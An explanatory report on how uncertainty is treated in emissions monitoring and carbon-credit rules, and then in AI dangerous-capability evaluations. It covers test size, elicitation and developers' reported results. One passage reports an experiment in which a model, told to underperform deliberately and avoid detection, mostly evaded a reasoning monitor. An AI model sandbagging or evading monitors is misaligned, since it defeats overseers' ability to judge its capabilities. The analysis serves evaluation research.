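The coal plant is in category C, so it needs tier 4. Suppose it weighs its coal on a conveyor scale under legal metrological control, the government inspection regime for instruments used in trade. The operator may then use the scale's maximum permissible error in service as the measurement uncertainty, without further evidence. If that error is 2%, the plant meets tier 3 but misses tier 4.

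The operator can try a more detailed uncertainty calculation, which may give a smaller figure. If that fails, it has to buy a better scale or show that tier 4 is technically infeasible or would incur unreasonable costs. Costs are unreasonable if they exceed the benefit, which the regulation calculates as

benefit = reduction in uncertainty × average annual emissions × reference price

The reference price has been €80 per tonne since 2024, up from €20. Cutting uncertainty from 2% to 1.5% would be worth 0.5% × 665,000 × €80, or €266,000 a year. If the new scale costs less than that per year, including depreciation, the operator has to buy it. If it costs more, the plant may stay at tier 3. A category B plant that emits 100,000 tonnes would have to spend at most €40,000 a year on the same improvement, and European Commission rules let it drop as far as tier 2. Authorities can accept even lower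 tiers for a transitional period if the operator has an improvement plan.

The formula gives operators a small reason to understate their uncertainty. If the operator could justify an uncertainty of 1.7% instead of 2%, the benefit of an upgrade would fall from €266,000 to €106,000, making it easier to argue that the new scale is too expensive.

Bias is a bigger concern because a scale that reads 1.5% low saves the plant about €800,000 a year in allowances, and the error could still fit within tier 4. The European Commission counts systematic errors as part of uncertainty, and instruments must be calibrated, but an error this small can be hard to notice. Commercial weighing offers some protection because a coal supplier loses money if the scale reads low. The plant may use the supplier's scale instead of its own if the plant shows that the supplier's scale meets at least the same tier, gives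 more reliable results and is less prone to control failures.

### When data are missing

If the scale breaks down for two weeks, the operator has to fill the gap with a conservative estimate, one that is unlikely to understate emissions. For plants that measure CO2 in the chimney, the regulation sets the substitute for a missing hourly concentration at the average for the year plus two standard deviations.

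Suppose the coal plant used this method, and its chimney gas averaged 12% CO2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Each missing hour would count as 13%. If the plant ran 8,000 hours a year and lost the data for 100 of them, it would have to pay for about 690 extra tonnes, or €55,000. A more erratic instrument would increase both the standard deviation and the charge. Operators of waste incinerators have a weaker incentive to avoid losing data, since they can discard a limited number of half-hours each day without replacing them.

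Under the formula, an operator who knows that emissions are more than two standard deviations above the average would still save money by losing the data.

### Fewer credits for doubtful reductions

Carbon credits raise a harder measurement problem because the number of credits depends on a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, gave credits to projects in developing countries and required conservative baselines. Under this conservativeness principle, a developer unsure of a value has to choose the one that yields fewer credits, so it uses a low figure for baseline emissions and a high figure for the project's own emissions.

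The CDM's rules for burning landfill methane can encourage measurement. A developer with an enclosed flare may either assume that the flare destroys 90% of the methane or measure its real efficiency. Suppose the flare receives 1,000 tonnes of methane a year and really destroys 98%. Measuring would let the developer claim another 80 tonnes of destroyed methane, worth about 2,240 credits if a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2. Those credits would bring in about €34,000 a year at €15 each, but only about €2,240 at €1. The incentive to measure therefore depends on the price of CDM credits, which collapsed after 2011.

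Optional default values are conservative only if the regulator sets them below what most projects achieve. A developer whose flare destroys only 85% of its methane would take the 90% default and earn more credits than it should.

### California's forests

California lets companies cover part of their emissions with credits from forest projects. Since 2015, CARB, the state's air regulator, has used a forest protocol that deducts sampling error from the carbon stock. Foresters measure trees in sample plots to estimate the forest's total carbon. They multiply the estimate's standard error by 1.645 to get a 90% confidence interval and express it as a percentage of the total.

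If this sampling error is 5% or less, CARB makes no deduction. Above 5%, it deducts the excess, so an 8% error leads to a 3% deduction. If the error is 20% or more, the deduction is 100%.

The deduction applies to all the carbon in the forest, not just the part above the baseline, so it removes a much larger share of the credits than its percentage suggests. Suppose a forest stores the equivalent of 1 million tonnes of CO2 and its baseline is 700,000. The table shows the credits for the first reporting period, ignoring wood products, effects on other land and the share of credits that CARB keeps as insurance.

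| Sampling error | Deduction from stock | Credits issued | Share of credits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 300,000 | 0% |
| 8% | 3% | 270,000 | 10% |
| 15% | 10% | 200,000 | 33% |
| 19.9% | 14.9% | 151,000 | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A developer can earn more credits by measuring more sample plots. Random sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of plots, so if 100 plots give an error of 8%, the developer needs 256 to reach 5%. The 156 additional plots earn 30,000 credits, which are worth $450,000 at $15 each, or about $2,900 per plot. Unless the forest is extremely remote, a plot should cost far less than that.

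After 256 plots, the incentive stops abruptly. The last plot before the threshold still earns about $1,500, and the next one earns nothing.

The developer can leave some of this sampling for later. If more plots reduce the deduction at a later verification, CARB can issue the credits it previously withheld. If the developer loses plots and the deduction rises, CARB treats the lost credits as an intentional reversal, as if the owner had cut down trees, and the developer has to compensate for them. Plot data also expire after 12 years, so a developer can't rely on one survey for the whole project.

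The environmental group CATF (2025) assessed the protocol and reported that CARB was planning to update it. CATF rated the protocol's requirement to monitor the stored carbon for 100 years as robust but the protocol's risk assessment as weak.

### National forests

Other programs credit whole countries or large regions for reducing deforestation. One of the main ones is the Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART), whose standard is called TREES. Winrock International's *REDD+ Uncertainty Training* gives the deduction in version 2.0 of the standard as

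deduction = 0.524 × (half-width of the 90% confidence interval / 1.645)

with the half-width as a percentage. Dividing by 1.645 gives the standard uncertainty. A bell curve has 70% of its area above the point 0.524 standard deviations below its mean, so the formula appears to credit an amount that the true reduction has a 70% chance of exceeding. For a country that reduces its emissions by 10 million tonnes, a half-width of 10% costs 319,000 credits and one of 40% costs 1.28 million.

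The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF), a World Bank program, sets deductions by uncertainty band instead. It deducts nothing for uncertainty up to 15%, then 4% up to 30%, 8% up to 60%, 12% up to 100%, and 15% beyond that. ERS's *Uncertainty & Conservativeness* describes a much stricter rule for ecosystem restoration projects, under which developers receive credits only for the lower bound of a 95% confidence interval. If errors are normally distributed, that deduction is almost four times the TREES deduction.

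| Half-width of the 90% interval | TREES 2.0 deduction | FCPF deduction | ERS deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 0% | 12% |
| 25% | 8.0% | 4% | 30% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 8% | 60% |
| 120% | 38.3% | 15% | 100% |

Under TREES, a national program always gains from better data because there is no threshold. Reducing the half-width from 40% to 20% would earn the country in the example another 638,000 credits, or $6.4 million at $10 each. Under the FCPF's rule, a program gains nothing by reducing the half-width from 59% to 31%, but going from 31% to 30% halves its deduction from 8% to 4%.

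The percentages in the table don't all refer to the same quantity. The FCPF uses the uncertainty of the reduction, whereas TREES uses the uncertainty of the emissions and applies the resulting percentage to the reduction. The choice of quantity matters a great deal because a reduction is usually a small difference between two large numbers.

Suppose a country's emissions fall from 100 to 90 million tonnes and each figure has a half-width of 20%. If the errors are independent, the reduction is 10 million tonnes, plus or minus 27 million. TREES deducts 6.4% and issues about 9.4 million credits, while the FCPF deducts its maximum of 15% and issues 8.5 million. To be 70% sure that the country had earned its credits, a program could issue only about 1.4 million, so both deductions are far too small to account for the doubt about whether emissions fell at all. Errors common to both emissions figures,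 such as a wrong value for the carbon in a hectare of forest, partly cancel and would bring the 1.4 million closer to what the programs issue.

According to the Rainforest Foundation US, ART revised the standard after a review in 2024 and 2025. ART released version 3.0 in June 2026, so new programs may face a different formula.

### Have deductions improved monitoring?

The evidence is thin and comes mostly from reviews of the rules. In *Monitoring, reporting and verifying emissions in the climate economy*, Bellassen, Stephan and colleagues (2015) compared 15 carbon pricing and management schemes. They found that most had only partial requirements to quantify uncertainty or partial incentives to reduce it, and some had neither. Monitoring costs per tonne depended mainly on the size of the source, even where the rules tried to reduce the burden on small emitters.

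In *Review of the experience with monitoring uncertainty requirements in the Clean Development Mechanism*, Shishlov and Bellassen (2016) examined the CDM's general guidelines, its ten most-used methodologies and four case studies. They found only limited incentives to reduce uncertainty, although some methodologies discounted uncertain emission reductions or let developers choose between measuring a value and using a conservative default. They recommended a common uncertainty standard for the whole mechanism. They also found that monitoring cost from a few cents to more than €1.20 per tonne, so a strict requirement could make some kinds of project unaffordable.

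These reviews show where an incentive existed, but not whether developers responded to it. A convincing test would compare similar projects before and after a program introduced a deduction, or check whether sampling errors in California projects cluster just below 5%. Such a cluster would be good evidence that developers add sample plots until the deduction disappears.

Countries with forest programs often report uncertainty incompletely. Winrock International cites a 2024 study by Butler and colleagues in which 91% of participating countries reported the uncertainty of their data on forest area and land use, but only 4% to 14% reported the uncertainty of the factors and equations used to convert those data into carbon. Winrock presents better data as a way to earn more credits and describes methods that can cut the uncertainty of tree biomass estimates by 30% to 50%. These are reasons to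 expect improvement, but they don't show that it has happened.

### A precise estimate of the wrong thing

These deductions deal mainly with random error, but a biased baseline can create far more undeserved credits. In *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025) criticized using average emissions over five years to predict emissions over the next five. In their preliminary analysis of historical data, this average was often a poor predictor for an individual country or region.

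The mistakes don't cancel across countries, because a country gets credits when its emissions happen to fall but doesn't have to return any when they happen to rise. Suppose 20 countries each have a baseline of 10 million tonnes a year and none does anything to protect its forests. If their emissions vary randomly around the baseline with a standard deviation of 15%, together they would earn about 12 million credits a year for no reduction at all. With a half-width of 20%, the TREES 2.0 deduction would remove only about 0.8 million of them.

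Schneider and colleagues also objected that the draft allowed a country to start its crediting period up to four years before ART accepted its initial proposal. The country could wait to see whether deforestation had fallen before deciding whether to apply, like an operator who repeats a test and submits the best result. They recommended ending this option and requiring countries to stay in the program for a minimum period, so that lucky and unlucky years have more time to balance out.

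California has a similar problem with leakage, which occurs when a protected forest causes more logging elsewhere. CARB's protocol assumes that other landowners make up for 20% of the reduction in harvesting. *The California Air Resources Board's US Forest offset protocol underestimates leakage*, which covers 36 projects, found that 82% of their credits, or about 80 million tonnes of CO2, probably did not represent real reductions because of how the protocol accounts for leakage. A sampling deduction of a few percent is very small compared with an error of that size. CARB (2021) maintains that its credits are real and go beyond a conservative business-as-usual scenario.

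Even the tree measurements can be biased without affecting the deduction. CARB requires an independent verifier to remeasure some plots, but the verifier accepts the developer's figures if the average difference is no more than about 6.6% of the carbon estimate. With the smallest sample the test permits, an inventory that is 5% too high would pass about two-thirds of the time. In the forest with 1 million tonnes, such an error could add 50,000 credits, more than the developer loses to the deduction at a sampling error of 8%.

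The deductions are still useful. Random error is the part a developer can reduce by spending money on fieldwork, so it makes sense to reward that spending. But a program could spend years refining its sampling rules while most of its undeserved credits come from the baseline.

### Leaving uncertainty out

Since a smaller uncertainty means more credits, developers also have a reason to leave sources of error out of the calculation. TREES 2.0 lets countries leave out the uncertainty of their allometric equations, which convert measurements such as trunk diameter into biomass. If all other sources give a half-width of 15% and the equations would add an independent 20%, the full half-width is 25%. Leaving out the equations' uncertainty reduces the deduction from 8.0% to 4.8%, which adds 319,000 credits on a reduction of 10 million tonnes.

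Winrock International argues that the FCPF's 15% cap on credit deductions keeps programs from losing credits when they report their uncertainty in full. That is true only for programs whose uncertainty is already above 100%. A program that reported a complete uncertainty of 50% instead of an incomplete 14% would lose 8% of its credits.

CARB avoids some of this by prescribing the biomass equations, so a California developer can't choose a favorable one. However, any bias in the official equations affects every project that uses them. For national programs, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which awards a quality label to carbon credits, relies on auditors. Its *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_Removals_2026* (2026) makes the label for one type of TREES credit conditional on published audit reports. The auditor must compare key inputs with other credible sources and check whether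 the sampling is conservative or captures all the uncertainty.

A companion decision, ICVCM's *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_HFLD_2026* (2026), requires a similar comparison of carbon stocks for countries with a lot of forest and little deforestation. Their credits depend partly on 0.05% of the carbon their forests store, so a country that overestimates its stock can earn more credits every year. ART had issued 58.4 million of these credits by May 2026, according to EDF's *Integrity Council outlines path forward for CCP eligibility of ART TREES HFLD* (2026).

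Deductions can also be too large. Neeff (2021) points out that the combined uncertainty of many programs is much lower than the uncertainty of each one, so discounting them separately may understate what forests contribute. If 25 equally large programs have independent errors and a half-width of 50% each, their total has a half-width of only 10%. TREES 2.0 would deduct 15.9% from each program, but the same formula would deduct only 3.2% from the total. A buyer who cares only about the total could reasonably accept the smaller deduction, but each program would then have much less reason to improve its own measurements.

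## Can an AI developer gain from a small or weak test of dangerous capabilities?

A small test rarely proves anything, so it helps an AI developer that treats its model as safe until the results prove otherwise, but hurts one that has to rule out the danger. Weak elicitation, which means too little effort to bring out what the model can do, is harder to guard against because it lowers the score itself. This helps the developer under either rule, and adding more tasks doesn't correct it.

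### How many tasks does a test need?

Suppose a developer considers a capability threshold reached only if the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate lies entirely above 50%. This rule, like the subtraction rule for chimneys, gives the party being tested the benefit of the doubt. With n independent tasks and a true success rate p, the standard uncertainty of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true rate is 65%, the standard uncertainty is about 11 percentage points with 20 tasks and 3 with 200.

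| Tasks | Successes needed | Chance of detection, true rate 65% | Chance of detection, true rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 25% | 80% |
| 50 | 33 | 51% | 99% |
| 100 | 61 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 115 | 99% | over 99.9% |

With 20 tasks, the developer would miss the model at 65% three times out of four. With 200, it would almost always notice.

The table uses exact intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual bell-curve formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. With 10 tasks, 8 successes would count as proof under that formula, but 9 are needed under the exact interval.

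The next table compares this rule with two others. Under the first, the developer checks only whether the score is above 50%. Under the second, it treats the model as dangerous unless the whole interval is below 50%. The dangerous model has a true rate of 65% and the harmless one 35%.

| Model counts as dangerous if | Dangerous model missed, 20 tasks | Dangerous model missed, 200 tasks | Harmless model flagged, 20 tasks | Harmless model flagged, 200 tasks |
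|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole interval is above 50% | 75% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Score is above 50% | 12% | under 0.1% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Any of the interval is at or above 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 75% | 1% |

Under the last rule, a developer with a harmless model has a good reason to pay for 200 tasks.

Detecting a difference between two models takes more data than showing that one model's rate of harmful responses is low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight test suites that measure this rate. If a new model halves the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the suites have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. In contrast, 400 prompts with no harmful responses would show, with 95% confidence, that one model's rate is below 0.75%.

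The same weakness affects claims that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. On a test with 322 questions, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time if the developer treated the two sets of answers as independent. Comparing the models question by question would detect the rise more often. A finding of "no significant change" may therefore be very weak evidence that the model's capabilities haven't increased.

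### Why related tasks count for less

These calculations assume that success on one task reveals nothing about success on another. Test designers often write several questions about the same experiment or piece of software, and a model that understands the material tends to get them all right. If the tasks come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

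If tasks come in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, 200 tasks provide as much information as 80 independent ones. The chance of detecting the model at 65% then falls from 99% to roughly 72%. With 20 tasks, equivalent to 8 independent ones, it falls from 25% to about 3%. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, credits Miller (2024) with working out how to apply such corrections and power calculations to AI tests.

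OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, includes a test with 156 questions about laboratory errors, three for each of 52 protocols. Astra scored 48.4%, against a threshold of 36.4%. If all the questions were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 41% to 56%, which is above the threshold. If Astra always got the three questions on a protocol all right or all wrong, the interval would run from about 35% to 62%, which includes the threshold. The correct interval is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second.

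Asking the same questions again averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the developer still learns about only 52 protocols.

### Weak elicitation is a bias

Suppose the model with a true success rate of 65% succeeds only 45% of the time in the developer's test because the developer gave it poor tools or too little time. The developer could then wrongly clear the model even under a rule that requires the whole interval to be below 50%. A larger test makes this more likely because it narrows the interval around 45%. The chance of wrongly clearing the model is about 6% with 20 tasks, 26% with 200, and 99% with 2,000.

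The confidence interval doesn't show the mistake, because it describes only the scatter around 45%, not what the model could have done with better tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

Safety training can also lower the score, because a model that refuses a dangerous question gets no credit for knowing the answer. On OpenAI's 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% threshold. The score rises to 90% if every refusal or evasive answer counts as a success, and to 86% if those questions are left out. OpenAI uses the 90% figure as a conservative upper bound, so it counts the threshold as exceeded. A developer that used only the raw score would have concluded that the model was below the threshold.

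A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when told to, but it doesn't show whether Astra would do so unprompted.

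### How much can better elicitation raise a score?

The UK's AI Security Institute measured the effect of two simple changes in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The institute gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and let them submit more than one answer. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except for the HealthBench budget gain, which is in that test's own points.

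| Test | Subject | Gain from going beyond the usual budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from larger token budgets varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Models gained little from extra tokens on the software tests, partly because the usual budgets for those tests were already large.

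Cybersecurity is closer to the capabilities that worry developers. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models the institute tested were still improving near the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large token budgets, so a developer that keeps the same budget from year to year may underestimate its models by a growing margin.

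Repeated submissions can also make a model look more capable than it would be in practice. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repetition added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, but someone following a biological protocol may not know for weeks, so the smaller gain is probably a better guide for biological tasks.

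Some of the largest differences come from developers' own dangerous-capability tests. Zach Stein-Perlman collected several in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test after giving its model one attempt, but the score was about 0.72 when it recalculated to allow several attempts. When other researchers redid some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for a model that had scored 0.51 when METR, an independent evaluator, tested it. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad, so they show how large the error can be but are weak evidence of its typical size.

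Public figures on further training are scarcer. OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it hadn't trained to refuse, on several tasks related to designing biological agents. It scored 0.35 on a protein task, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary model, and 0.45 on a virus task, compared with 0.42. Refusal training therefore made little difference to scores on these tasks. These results don't show what a determined group could achieve by training the model specifically for biological design.

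### What do developers report?

OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model has reached the level it calls High, at which the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The table gives approximate intervals for the score that counts refusals as correct, assuming all the questions are independent.

| Test | Questions | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | 95% interval | Threshold |
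|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 58–68% | 31% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 36–55% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.5–96% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 55–71% | 36.4% |

OpenAI compares the scores themselves with the thresholds. It counts three of the four thresholds as exceeded and treats Astra as High. If it had required proof that the whole interval was above the threshold, the 60-question test wouldn't have counted, even at 90%. If it had required proof that the model was below the threshold, the published protocols test would have counted too, because 54% is just inside the interval.

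The thresholds are uncertain as well. The 54% threshold is the score of the 80th-percentile expert among 19 scientists. With so few people, the true 80th percentile could plausibly be anywhere between the eighth-best score and the best.

For the more serious Critical level in biology, OpenAI relies on four other tests, whose thresholds are preliminary and partly based on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it doesn't need to treat the model as Critical. But OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do, and a lower bound below a threshold doesn't rule out a true capability above it. To support its conclusion, OpenAI also needs to argue that better elicitation wouldn't close the gap, for example between Astra's score of 0.53 and the threshold of 0.60 in predicting which virus shells assemble correctly.

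Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, relies much more on expert judgment. The threshold in dispute, CB-2, concerns whether the model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability in both automated tests relevant to CB-2. In one, Anthropic compared the model's eight attempts at designing RNA sequences with the results of 57 skilled people.

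Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient. It concluded that the model remains below CB-2 mainly because human testers found that the model had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made errors that only an expert would catch. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, apparently 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the third rated it 0. A 95% confidence interval for the average of those three ratings would be wider than the whole scale.

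No expert gave the model a 4, the score for a world-leading specialist. But if a quarter of all suitable experts would give a 4, a panel of three would include none of them 42% of the time, and a panel of ten would include none 6% of the time. The written explanations are therefore more informative than the ratings. A chemist who finds a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten has found a real weakness, even if the panel is small.

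The results of another exercise were less reassuring. Five biologists, each working with a language model specialist, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the general microbiologists' work from the plant disease specialists'. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, although the specialists still did slightly better.

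Anthropic sometimes assesses a model by comparing it with a stronger one. It placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automated AI research because Sonnet 5 was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This argument is efficient if the judgment about the stronger model is sound, but any mistake in that judgment carries over to the weaker model. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

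Google gave Gemini between 10 and 200 tries at each hacking challenge and counted one success as a solution, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A model that succeeds on 2% of tries has an 18% chance of solving a challenge within 10 tries and a 98% chance within 200.

Gemini solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the old set, which triggered an alert. It solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set of complete, multi-stage attacks, and Google concluded that the model was below the threshold. If those 13 are a random sample of such attacks, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 25%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much damage one successful attack would do.

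For AI research skills, Google reports 95% intervals based on 24 runs of each of five tasks. These intervals measure how much results vary by chance between runs, but not how much they would change if Google used five different tasks.

Google ran some of its tests, including the full chemical and biological ones, on an earlier version of Gemini and argued that the final version was not materially more capable. That argument depends on having enough data to notice a change. Google's stated policy does put the burden on the developer, since a model gets the protections for a threshold unless Google can rule out that the model has reached it.

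### The 2024 dispute over significance

The same problem is worse in trials with people, because each participant is so expensive. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On average, participants with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI reported that the differences were not statistically significant and that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift.

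Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected to OpenAI's significance test. OpenAI had measured several outcomes and adjusted for the number of comparisons, which makes it harder for any one outcome to reach significance. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that outcome.

Adjusting for multiple comparisons is standard when the main worry is a false alarm, as when a company tests many drugs and hopes that one works. In a safety test, missing a real danger is the worse mistake, and the adjustment makes it more likely. With 25 people in each group, an ordinary test has 80% power only if the true effect is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. If the researchers adjust for ten comparisons, the effect has to be more than one standard deviation for the same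 power. A nonsignificant result therefore did not rule out a substantial effect, especially among the biologists.

Later trials weren't necessarily larger. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. With nine people in each group, the effect would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The institute listed no human trials for the other six companies as of July 2025, although one of them, OpenAI, had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

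### What critics have found

Stein-Perlman mainly complained that companies don't explain how their results support their conclusions. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or clearly outperformed experts on three of four biology tests, but didn't explain why it thought the model lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. AI Lab Watch also criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, reasoning that someone can probably easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten.

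None of the three companies seems to have published a direct reply, but some of their later reports answer part of the criticism. OpenAI now gives a threshold and an expert baseline for each of its High-level biology tests, and Anthropic explains at length which weaknesses decided the CB-2 question. Neither change shows whether the elicitation was good enough.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, agrees with Anthropic that the model is probably below CB-2. But it criticizes the decision for depending too heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts and because no outside group checked it. It also questions the elicitation in the RNA task. The model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50 at list prices, while the human participants had two to three hours, which the reviewers value at $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimate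 that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources and ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget.

Outsiders often can't tell how good a test was. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and asked developers to be more open where their reporting is limited.

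### Do developers keep tests weak on purpose?

A finding of danger creates burdens for the developer. Anthropic accepts that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, and it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it wants to widen access because the model can help researchers develop medical treatments. A developer whose test fails to detect that a model has crossed a danger threshold avoids these burdens, at least until something goes wrong.

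But small and weak tests also have ordinary causes. Running 100 tasks five times each with 10 million tokens per attempt takes 5 billion tokens, which cost $250,000 at $50 per million. A leading developer pays less than that and can afford it, but it has many tests to run before each release. Experts in chemical weapons are hard to find even with enough money. Google recruited 610 people online to study whether Gemini could manipulate them, while Anthropic had three chemists for its test. The difference is easier to explain by cost than by a wish to avoid bad news, since Google had as much reason to avoid it.

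Developers also want to advertise how capable their models are, which should encourage them to elicit strong performance in tests. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how companies make their models look better than they are, and notes that the exaggeration may be unintentional because performance is hard to measure. The incentive to elicit strong performance is greatest in coding and mathematics, where high scores sell the product, and weaker for weapons knowledge, where they bring restrictions.

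Several choices in these reports went against the developers' immediate interests. OpenAI counted refusals as successes and announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Google included two hacking challenges that Gemini had solved through an unintended shortcut, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that the company had also treated an earlier product as High without definitive evidence. These choices do not prove that the other tests were strong, but they are hard to reconcile with a general policy of keeping scores low.

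Comparing a developer's settings across its own tests would give better evidence about intent. If the developer routinely gives a model many attempts and a large token budget on the benchmarks it advertises, but one attempt and a small budget on tests of dangerous capabilities, cost alone wouldn't explain the difference. An outsider can make that comparison only if the developer publishes the settings for both.

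## What have AI developers done when tests could not rule out a danger?

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times added safeguards to a model because their tests couldn't show that it was safe, even though they hadn't shown that it was dangerous. This precaution makes doubt count against the developer, just as ISO 14253-1 makes it count against a supplier that claims its parts conform. It removes most of what a developer could gain from a small test. But the developer still decides when it has ruled out a danger, and it has the least reason to take precautions when the safeguards would be expensive.

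### A small test now hurts the developer

Under the reversed rule, the developer can skip the extra safeguards only if the whole 95% interval is below the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, as in the earlier example, a harmless model with a true success rate of 35% meets this condition about 25% of the time when tested on 20 tasks and 99% of the time when tested on 200.

How much a developer will pay for the larger test depends on how much it would save by avoiding the safeguards. If each task costs $2,000 to write and grade, the 180 extra tasks cost $360,000. They raise the chance of clearing the model by 74 percentage points, so they are worth buying if the safeguards would cost more than about $490,000. A developer that already runs the same safeguards on its other models may save less than that, and would then have no financial reason to run the larger test.

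Clearing a model takes far more data when its true rate is close to the threshold. A harmless model with a true rate of 45% would pass a 200-task test only about a quarter of the time. A company that releases a new model every few months may have to decide before it has enough data to tell whether the model is below the threshold.

### The first designations

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold. The model was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tasks, and some outside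 testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, did not approach the threshold.

After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the protections proved necessary, partly to gain practice, so the test results were not the only reason for protecting Opus 4. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how the company would respond to an inconclusive test it hadn't prepared for.

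The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people to report ways around them. To prevent theft of the model, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

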